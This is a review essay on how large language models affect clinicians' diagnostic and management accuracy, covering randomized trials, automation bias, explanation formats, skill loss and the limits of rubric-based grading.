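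Generalists should need the most help with rare diseases, but there is little randomized evidence on them. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 42 orthopedic physicians on 40 cases. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among intermediate-level physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior physicians. But the physicians diagnosed the same cases twice, with no control group, and the nephrology trial shows that such a comparison can overstate the gain by 12 points.

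### How the advice reaches the clinician

Two randomized studies tested how advice is delivered. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether the doctor or the model should go first. The team wrote instructions for GPT-4 to analyze a case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticize both. Of 70 US doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before they answered, and 43 answered before seeing it.

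The average score was 85% when the model went first and 82% when the doctor did, an adjusted difference of 3.0 points (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). Doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone when the model went first (1.1 to 16), but this was a secondary outcome, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

The study had no separate group without AI. *From Tool to Teammate*, the 2025 preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, explains that the 75% reported for conventional resources is the average score for first answers from doctors who had not yet seen the model's view. Those doctors gained 6.8 points when they revised their answers, but this is a before-and-after comparison. The doctors who saw the model's view first scored 9.9 points above the same baseline (4.7 to 15). Because the doctors were randomly assigned to the two groups, that figure is closer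 to the result of an ordinary randomized trial. It would still be too high if the doctors in the other group saved their effort for the second round.

GPT-4 was also less independent when it answered after the doctors. The doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and GPT-4 was instructed to finish its analysis before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

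Reviews of human-AI teamwork don't settle the order in which clinicians and AI should work. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. Those studies covered many kinds of AI, so the result may not apply to conversations with an LLM.

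The form of the answer may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists worked alone or saw one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4:

| What GPT-4 supplied | Gain over no AI, in points (95% CI) | GPT-4's own accuracy |
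|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first, 80% for all five |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

The step-by-step version did best, but its first diagnosis was also the most accurate, so the radiologists who saw it had better advice as well as a fuller explanation. The researchers tried to separate these two effects. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but not when they looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong. In those cases, the radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list.

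That second analysis leaves out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference, so it may have missed a real effect. To test the format alone, researchers would have to write the same diagnosis in all three forms.

### What the pooled estimate adds

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten. They could combine only two of these for scores on diagnosis and management. On average, clinicians with an LLM scored 4.88 points higher (95% CI 0.65 to 9.12).

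Those two studies are almost certainly the GPT-4 trials of diagnosis and management. Pooling their results (2 and 6.5 points) by a standard method reproduces the meta-analysis's average and interval to within a hundredth of a point. The meta-analysis therefore adds no evidence of benefit beyond those trials, and it was done too early to include the nephrology trial or the copilot study.

Wang and colleagues also give a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. It runs from −31.65 to 41.42 points, which includes both great harm and great benefit, because two studies provide almost no information about how much the effect varies between settings.

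Even recent reviews can miss much of the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) calls the 2024 study by Goh and colleagues the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Sánchez searched in July and August 2026, after the nephrology trial had appeared, but chose studies selectively rather than trying to find them all.

### Why the results differ

LLMs may help more with management than with diagnosis, but no trial has randomized doctors in a way that would isolate the type of task. The contrast between the two GPT-4 trials suggests this difference, as do the AMIE trial and the Dutch results. However, the management trial also included some questions about diagnosis, and physicians with GPT-4 gained 12.1 points on those (3.1 to 21.0), compared with 6.1 on the management questions. The nephrology trial also found a large gain in diagnosis alone. *Calibrated Reliance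 on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists the information available, the scoring and the way physicians used the model as other possible reasons for the contrast between the GPT-4 trials.

How much better the model is than the unassisted clinician explains more of the variation. A useful measure is the share of that gap that clinicians close when they get help:

share closed = (score with help − score without help) / (model's score − score without help).

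In the Pakistan trial, the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone was 39 points (27.5 + 11.5), and doctors using the model closed about 71% of it (27.5/39). In the nephrology trial, the gap was almost 40 points, and participants closed about half. In the management trial, the gap was only 7.3 points, so physicians gained just 6.5 points even though they closed 89% of it. Clinicians can therefore gain little from a model that is hardly better than they are, unless the two make different mistakes.

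The 2024 diagnostic trial doesn't fit this explanation. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted doctors, but doctors who used it scored only about 2 points higher. The 16-point gap is uncertain, since its confidence interval extends down to 2 points, and if the gap was that small, the doctors using GPT-4 closed all of it. If the gap really was about 16 points, they must have failed to get good advice from GPT-4 or failed to use the advice they got.

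Poor prompting is one possible reason. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, and in both studies the unassisted doctors scored about 75% and the model about 90%. They conclude that their structured system produced the larger gain, 9.9 points compared with 2 in the 2024 trial. Assuming the studies are independent, the 95% interval for the 7.9-point difference runs from about 0 to 16, so the difference is at the edge of statistical significance.

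The doctors also differed in their use of AI. Only 16% of those in the 2024 trial used the chatbot every week, while 39% of those in the later study used generative AI that often. To test whether structure helps, researchers would have to randomize doctors to plain chat or the structured system in the same study. Plain chat can't be the whole problem, because doctors in Pakistan gained so much with ordinary access to GPT-4o.

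Both groups in the Pakistan trial received training, as the registration by Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, required. The trial therefore measures the effect of access to AI among trained doctors and can't show what untrained doctors would have gained. Training is still a popular explanation for the result, and Bentegeac and colleagues take the trial as support for the idea that preparing users makes AI more effective. The Pakistan team has since tested trained doctors on planted errors, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

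The size of the gain also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. In the nephrology and copilot studies, the control group had no reference works, so any good source of medical information might have produced part of the benefit. A hospital whose doctors already use UpToDate should expect a smaller gain. But the Pakistani control group had conventional resources and still scored 27.5 points lower, so the gain can be large even when the control group has references.

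The evidence conflicts on whether models help more with difficult cases. The copilot seemed to help most with the hardest ones, but much of that pattern could be an artifact. In the three-country trial, GPT-4o raised management scores less on demanding cases than on standard ones, by 14.1 points in Indonesia and 12.1 in Kenya, perhaps because demanding cases are harder for the model too. For a rare disease, the benefit probably depends on whether the case is hard because the doctor has never seen the disease, which a model can often make up for, or because the findings are ambiguous or missing.

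Randomized studies have tested only two of these explanations, the order of opinions and the format of the answer, and neither study gave a clear result. The other explanations come from comparing trials that differ in many ways. The table lists the trials, with effects in percentage points unless marked as an odds ratio (OR).

| Participants and task | Help | Comparison | Effect (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
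| 50 US doctors, diagnosis | Chat with GPT-4 | Usual resources | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| 92 doctors, management | Chat with GPT-4 | Usual resources | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| 97 clinicians, kidney disease | Prepared answer from GPT-5 | No AI or other resources | OR 2.8 (1.5 to 5.2) |
| 13 Spanish family doctors, simulated consultations | Live copilot based on GPT-4o | No AI or other resources | 12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) |
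| 58 trained doctors in Pakistan, diagnosis | GPT-4o | Usual resources | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |
| 249 doctors, primary care: Kenya | GPT-4o | No AI | 18.0 (12.7 to 23.2) |
| Same trial: Indonesia | GPT-4o | No AI | 10.7 (5.7 to 15.7) |
| Same trial: Netherlands | GPT-4o | No AI | 7.2 (3.7 to 10.7) |
| 68 German students, rheumatology | Chat with GPT-4o after a first answer | Books and websites | OR 7.0 (3.8 to 14.4) |
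| 70 US doctors, diagnosis | Structured GPT-4, model first | Same system, doctor first | 3.0 (−1.7 to 7.6) |
| 101 US radiologists, diagnosis | GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | No AI | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

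## Whether clinicians catch the model's mistakes

In most of these trials, clinicians scored higher on average with a model's help. But the average can rise even if some clinicians abandon a correct answer for the model's wrong one. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment or the evidence is reason enough to reject it. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a model's mistakes needs to know how often they make this error.

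### Two acceptance rates

A clinician who reviews a model's advice acts as a filter. Two rates describe how well the filter works: the share of good suggestions the clinician accepts, and the share of bad ones. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions that would each change the plan, 80 of them good and 20 bad. If the clinician accepts 70% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, the plan gains

0.70 × 80 = 56 improvements and 0.60 × 20 = 12 new errors.

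This clinician's review barely lowers the share of bad suggestions, from 20% of the model's advice to 18% of the advice accepted (12 of 68). Accepting suggestions at random would have left the share at 20%. If the clinician had accepted only 20% of the bad suggestions, the plan would have gained the same 56 improvements with 4 new errors instead of 12. Safety therefore depends on how much more often the clinician accepts good suggestions than bad ones.

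Whether the advice does more good than harm also depends on how serious the errors are. If every improvement does the same amount of good, the average error would have to do 56/12, or about 4.7, times as much harm to cancel the benefit. The errors could, for example, be a mix of needless tests, each counted as a harm of 0.2, and dangerous treatments, each counted as a harm of 20, with each improvement counted as a benefit of 1. If 10 of the 12 errors are needless tests and 2 are dangerous treatments, the harm is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 20 = 42, which is less than the benefit of 56. If 3 are dangerous, the harm is 61.8, which is more than the benefit. One more dangerous suggestion in a hundred is enough to reverse the result, and a trial with a few hundred answers can hardly measure how often such a rare error gets through.

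Clinicians still need to check a better model's suggestions. If only 5 in 100 are bad but clinicians have stopped checking and accept every suggestion, 5 errors get through, one more than the careful clinician let through from the worse model.

### A trial with planted errors

Models often make too few errors on their own for researchers to measure reliably how often clinicians catch them, so some researchers insert errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources, both or neither. Half of the physicians had access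 to GPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

Three blinded physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
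| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on each case with flawed advice was about 28 points in the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. If the flawed advice had no effect on participants who didn't consult it, the loss among those who did was about 40 points (28/0.7).

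On the flawed cases, one group received wrong advice while the other received useful help, so this loss combines the harm from the wrong advice with the benefit of the useful help. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the two effects or show how much harm the wrong advice did compared with working alone. It also had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias but can't show whether training reduced it.

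The trial also had errors in half of its cases, far more than a good model makes in ordinary use. Doctors who see errors that often may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would if one case in fifty were wrong. If so, the trial understates how often they would accept bad advice in ordinary use.

### When the model makes its own mistakes

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* measured how often physicians accepted a model's correct and incorrect answers, using errors the model made on its own. The researchers built CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and passages, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to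 right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers calculated the rates only from decisions where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. Physicians adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. They gave up a right answer 35.4% of the time (17 of 48) when CORA was wrong. The gap of 29 percentage points is much wider than in the worked example, though the second rate is based on few decisions.

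Clinicians in the nephrology trial did better at resisting GPT-5's bad advice and worse at using its good advice. When Everett and colleagues had doctors answer first and then read GPT-4's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, by a single point in 11 of those 12.

Doctors caught far fewer errors in a different task. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

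Whether doctors start from their own answer or the model's draft may explain much of this contrast. A doctor who has already given a diagnosis must be persuaded to change it before a wrong suggestion has any effect, whereas errors in a draft remain unless the doctor corrects them. If this is right, a model that writes the management plan is riskier than one that comments on the doctor's plan, even if both give the same advice.

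There is little evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. But the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored all the chatbot's advice, good or bad, and a few copied errors would hardly change the notes as a whole.

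### Why subspecialty advice is hard to check

A clinician needs some reason to think a model's suggestion is wrong before rejecting it, but a general cardiologist who knew enough to notice a misread gene variant would have had less need to consult the model. General experience may not help much, because, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes, a clinician with long experience may still have little or no mental picture of a particular disease.

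The clearest experiment on expertise comes from breast imaging and did not involve an LLM. Sánchez describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were again wrong far more often than in practice.

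Smaller studies had similar findings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents with more radiology training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but an effect that large among only 20 residents needs confirmation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that nonspecialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to verify.

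*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this group with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study, who relied little on AI when classifying skin images. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise is only one possible reason for the difference.

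Some evidence on the other side comes from *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), in which nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading an AI's recommendations. They relied on it most for hospital and specialist cases outside their usual work, yet made very few harmful changes. This suggests that those physicians used that model safely, but it is weaker evidence that they could catch its mistakes. If nearly all the suggestions were sound, accepting them without any check would also have looked safe.

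In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. A mistaken specialist could therefore mislead a family doctor in an electronic consultation as badly as a mistaken model could. However, the specialist is more likely to recognize when a question is beyond their expertise.

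The evidence that less expert clinicians accept more bad advice is fairly consistent, but most of it comes from experiments with images and small groups. None of these experiments gave generalists and subspecialists the same flawed advice about a rare disease, so the size of a general cardiologist's disadvantage is unknown.

### Unnecessary suggestions and omissions

The type of error may matter as much as the clinician's expertise. In the 204-case study, AMIE's serious errors were mostly unnecessary care, while the cardiologists' were mostly omissions. A cardiologist who sees a needless test in the model's answer can cross it out. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be harder to find because nothing on the page shows them. If so, a model that suggests too much could complement a cardiologist who writes too little.

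Direct evidence for the claim is weak. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, apparently the one on patients' messages, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The study used only four flawed drafts, so it could easily have missed a difference. But physicians missed most errors of both kinds, so the study doesn't support the idea that they readily catch errors they can see.

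Noticing a suggestion is also easier than judging it. Any cardiologist will see that the model's answer includes an invasive study of the heart's rhythm, but has to know the disease to say that this patient doesn't need one. Deleting the suggestion may also feel riskier than keeping it, because doctors seldom hear about an unnecessary test they ordered but may have to explain why they crossed out one that would have found something.

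When a model omits something, it can make the clinician more likely to miss it too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a cardiologist who would otherwise have thought of family screening might overlook it after reading a long, orderly plan that leaves it out.

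The AMIE trial offers indirect support for the optimistic view, since serious errors fell overall, but it leaves the second acceptance rate unknown.

### Sources and explanations

Many clinical tools show their sources so that doctors can check the advice. In the CORA study, physicians accepted more advice, both good and bad, when a source seemed to support it.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Gap |
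|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 points |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 26 points |

When an answer appeared to have support, physicians were also worse at telling good advice from bad, and their rates were close to the 70% and 60% in the worked example. It was reasonable to trust such answers more, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting passage and 65.8% of the others. The problem was passages that covered the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer.

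The 23 decisions in that part of the table are too few for a precise estimate. The physicians also judged the passages themselves, so the researchers did not randomize apparent support, and a physician already inclined to accept an answer may have rated its sources more favorably. The study encouraged more careful checking than a busy clinic would, because the researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and required a rating for every passage. They suggest that tools should warn when a search found little and show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, but they have not tested either idea.

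Explanations have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most. They also measured how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

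| What GPT-4 supplied | Match when GPT-4 was right | Match when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranked list did worst on both counts. Spitzer and colleagues think that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set and discourage doctors from considering others, and that the step-by-step version helped radiologists spot flaws in the reasoning. The figures don't fit the second explanation very well. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed the short answer about as rarely as the step-by-step one, and they accepted 94% of correct diagnoses even when the step-by-step explanation contained mistakes.

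Giving the same wrong answer as GPT-4 also doesn't prove that a radiologist was influenced by it, since the radiologist might have made the same mistake unaided. GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step version and seven in the ranked list, so the wrong answers in one version may have been more plausible than those in another.

### Stated uncertainty, first answers and second checks

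A model could instead mark its less certain suggestions. In the worked example, suppose it marks 14 of the 20 bad suggestions and 16 of the 80 good ones, and clinicians are half as likely to accept a marked suggestion. The plan then ends up with about 50 improvements and 8 errors, instead of 56 and 12. If the marks fall on 20% of good and bad suggestions alike, the plan still loses about 6 improvements, but it avoids only about 1 error instead of 4.

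The remedy therefore works only if the model's confidence is higher when its answers are right. In the dental radiology study, the models' stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers. Newer models' confidence may match their accuracy better, but none of the experiments here tested whether stated uncertainty helps clinicians reject bad advice.

Having doctors answer before they see the model's advice is easier to arrange. It gives them something to compare with the advice, and it may explain why the nephrologists so rarely switched to a wrong diagnosis. But the CORA physicians also answered first, and they still abandoned a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. In the one trial that randomized the order, doctors who answered first scored no higher than those who saw the model's advice first, though the trial was not designed to measure how often doctors accept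 bad advice.

Doctors who answer before seeing the model's analysis may still not compare the two carefully. Everett and colleagues found that, of the 43 doctors who answered first, 14 typed nothing to the model beyond what the study required, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading its analysis. Of the 27 who saw the model's view first, only 3 asked it nothing further.

A second model could check the first, but it may miss the same omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of having an LLM compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. The LLMs had to distinguish a flawed note from a clean version of the same note, and a score of 0.5 was chance. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

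They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive version of this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it falsely flagged 6.2% of clean notes. Subspecialty advice has no transcript to list the facts from, so somebody would have to write the list from a guideline. That list would be much like the printed checklist that the AMIE trial did not test.

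### Loss of skill with regular use

All of these safeguards assume that clinicians stay able to check the model's answers. The main evidence that they may lose this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which AI marks possible growths on live video. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI might make endoscopists detect fewer adenomas when they work without it.

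The mix of patients or other things may have changed between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed endoscopists at a single center from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and found no such decline in their detection rate without AI. Regular work in rooms without AI may have kept them in practice. Both studies were observational and their results conflict, so the question remains open.

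Even if the Polish decline is real and entirely due to AI, it has to be weighed against the benefit when AI is in use. AI raised detection by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points in two randomized trials that Sánchez reports. If detection falls by 6 points whenever AI is off, a hospital would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 29% of procedures, based on the first trial's gain (6/20.4), or 41%, based on the second's (6/14.8). Neither trial measured whether patients got fewer cancers.

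Finding a growth on a video is a different skill from judging a management plan, and none of these studies measured skill loss from LLMs. Generalists also have little subspecialty skill to lose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes two other risks that are more relevant to them. Clinicians may never develop a skill because AI does the work, or they may learn something false from its errors. A cardiologist who accepts a wrong reading of a gene variant may apply it to the next patient without asking the model. Clinicians could also learn good practice this way, and a cardiologist who has been reminded many times about family screening may no longer need the reminder.

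## Why graders who read notes and doctors who saw the patient disagree

Most trials of LLM advice measure success by having blinded experts, who see only the text, grade written answers. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared such grades with those of physicians in Nigeria who had examined the same patients. The two groups disagreed about whether the LLM had helped.

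### Rubrics and the errors they miss

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. For HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for each question, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets each one. Suppose the rubric for a patient with a thickened heart has only two criteria, 7 points for screening the family and 3 for an exercise test. An answer that recommends both gets full marks even if it also recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, because no criterion covers the dose.

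In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often benchmark rubrics miss clinical errors. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another LLM insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a drug the patient must not take. An LLM then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks tested, the most common result was a tie. On a scale where 1 means the original always scores higher and 0.5 means the rubric doesn't distinguish the two versions, HealthBench reached 0.599. Yet clinicians who reviewed a sample of the inserted errors judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

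The AMIE studies are less prone to this problem because subspecialists were asked whether an answer contained any clinically significant error. A physician who reads the whole answer can object to a dose that nobody anticipated. But the response to such an open question depends more on what the grader knows and notices.

### Facts that never reach the note

Graders also can't consider what nobody wrote down. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared recordings of 49 visits to US veterans' clinics with the clinicians' notes. Only 15 notes fully covered the medical issues the patient raised. Nearly half of all the notes contained information the reviewers could not confirm from the transcript, possibly because templates had filled it in. In an earlier study that the paper summarizes, actors posed as patients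 and secretly recorded 105 visits. The notes left out 455 findings and falsely recorded 181, or about four omissions and two false entries per visit.

If a patient mentions chest pain when climbing stairs but the clinician records only a cough, a sensible plan for the cough will look good to a grader who reads the note. Nothing in the note would lead an LLM to flag the plan either, so the grader and the LLM can both be wrong because the note omits the chest pain.

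### Length and style

Longer answers can have a large scoring advantage, which OpenAI's length adjustment tries to remove. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise and detailed answers to the same cases. The detailed answers were three to four times as long and scored higher. Some of the extra text was presumably useful, so bias doesn't explain the whole difference. LLM graders also favor longer answers when ranking them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one set of questions.

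Clinicians similarly tended to prefer the longer answer in *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 26,804 blinded comparisons of LLM answers by more than 736 clinicians. Length, clarity and completeness predicted their choices slightly better than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. The paper's conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety is stronger than its data support. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated as more harmful in only 4% of comparisons. In another 42%, they rated the two answers as equally harmless, so they must have chosen on other grounds.

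Raters do not always prefer the longer answer. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), the longer answer won 98.7% of the decisive comparisons on spine patients, but only 37% when raters compared GPT-5 with the researchers' own model on obesity patients.

Rewriting answers to hide their style may not fully blind the graders. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which tested AMIE at a primary care clinic, graders of the rewritten texts guessed the source correctly 59% of the time (95% CI 49 to 69). That range is consistent with either pure guessing or a fair ability to tell the sources apart.

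In a blinding check in *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 clinicians tried to spot the AI-written case report in each of five pairs, and 26 of them were right no more than three times. That is exactly the number expected from guessing, so the blinding seems to have worked. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), physicians correctly identified the source in only 26% of 62 attempts, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that they could tell the texts apart but mistook the AI's for the human's and vice versa. A grader biased toward human writing would then have favored the AI.

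### Disagreement between graders

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians reached a kappa of 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports 0.89 on a similar measure, so agreement can be much better on some material.

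Missing information seems to increase disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of HealthBench cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the question was complete but the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

If graders' mistakes are random, they tend to hide a real benefit. Suppose 30% of unassisted answers and 15% of assisted ones contain a serious error, and graders catch 70% of the flawed answers but also flag 10% of the sound ones. They will report errors in

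0.70 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 28% of unassisted answers and

0.70 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 19% of assisted answers.

The true difference is 15 percentage points, but the measured difference is 9. Graders' preference for length or style is more dangerous for a trial, because it can raise one group's scores and make a benefit appear where there is none.

### A study with physicians who examined the patients

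Abaluck and colleagues note that earlier studies of LLM support in working clinics, including one in Kenya, relied on reviewers of written records. Their own study took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have three-year diplomas. The worker drafted a care plan, an LLM commented on it, and the worker could then revise it. The model was GPT-4, according to *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025).

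Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. Later, usually that evening or the next day, the physician graded the worker's two plans without being told which was the draft.

Every patient had both a draft and a revised plan, so the comparison is within patients. Only the order in which the physician read the two plans was randomized, which mattered because physicians tended to judge the first plan more harshly. For the first few weeks, a software error always put the draft first, so the analysis of physicians' grades includes only the 491 patients seen after the team fixed it. Measures that don't depend on a grader's opinion cover all 660 patients.

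As in the study of AMIE on 204 patients, nobody in the Nigerian study took a second look without the LLM's help. But in Nigeria, the second look would probably have made the LLM seem more helpful than it was, so it can't easily explain why the study found little benefit.

### What the physicians and the reviewers concluded

In response to the feedback, the workers changed the diagnoses in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care, but the on-site physicians found at least one error in 64% of the drafts.

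Three academic physicians from Kano, with four years of postgraduate training, also graded plans for 59 patients. Two of the physicians graded the plans for each patient. The research team picked patients whose draft plan the on-site physician had rated as very harmful, or whose rating changed a lot after the revision. These patients are not typical, so the fairest comparison is with the on-site physicians' grades for the same 59. The table shows how the revised plans differed from the drafts, in percentage points.

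| Outcome | On-site physicians, all patients with grades | On-site physicians, 59 patients | Academic reviewers, same 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan contains any error | −0.9 | −3.6 | −15.8 |
| Plan could cause short-term harm | −1.8 | −5.0 | −12.5 |
| Plan could cause long-term harm | −0.9 | −6.5 | −8.4 |
| Grader judged this plan the less harmful | +2.8 | −7.1 | +25.4 |

All of the academic reviewers' results are statistically significant, and none of the on-site physicians' results in the table are. That alone doesn't prove the two groups disagreed, because estimates from 59 patients are imprecise. If we treat their grades as independent, the gap between the groups is 12.2 points on errors (95% confidence interval about −1 to 25) and 32.5 points on which plan was less harmful (6 to 59). The second gap is harder to attribute to chance.

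The on-site physicians noticed some small improvements. The share of plans that lacked a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41.1%. But the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients, and the share of plans with a missing diagnosis did not change.

Imperfect blinding probably didn't hide a benefit from the LLM. When physicians guessed which plan was the revised one, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to grade a plan more favorably if they thought the LLM had contributed to it. Together, these would have made the LLM look better.

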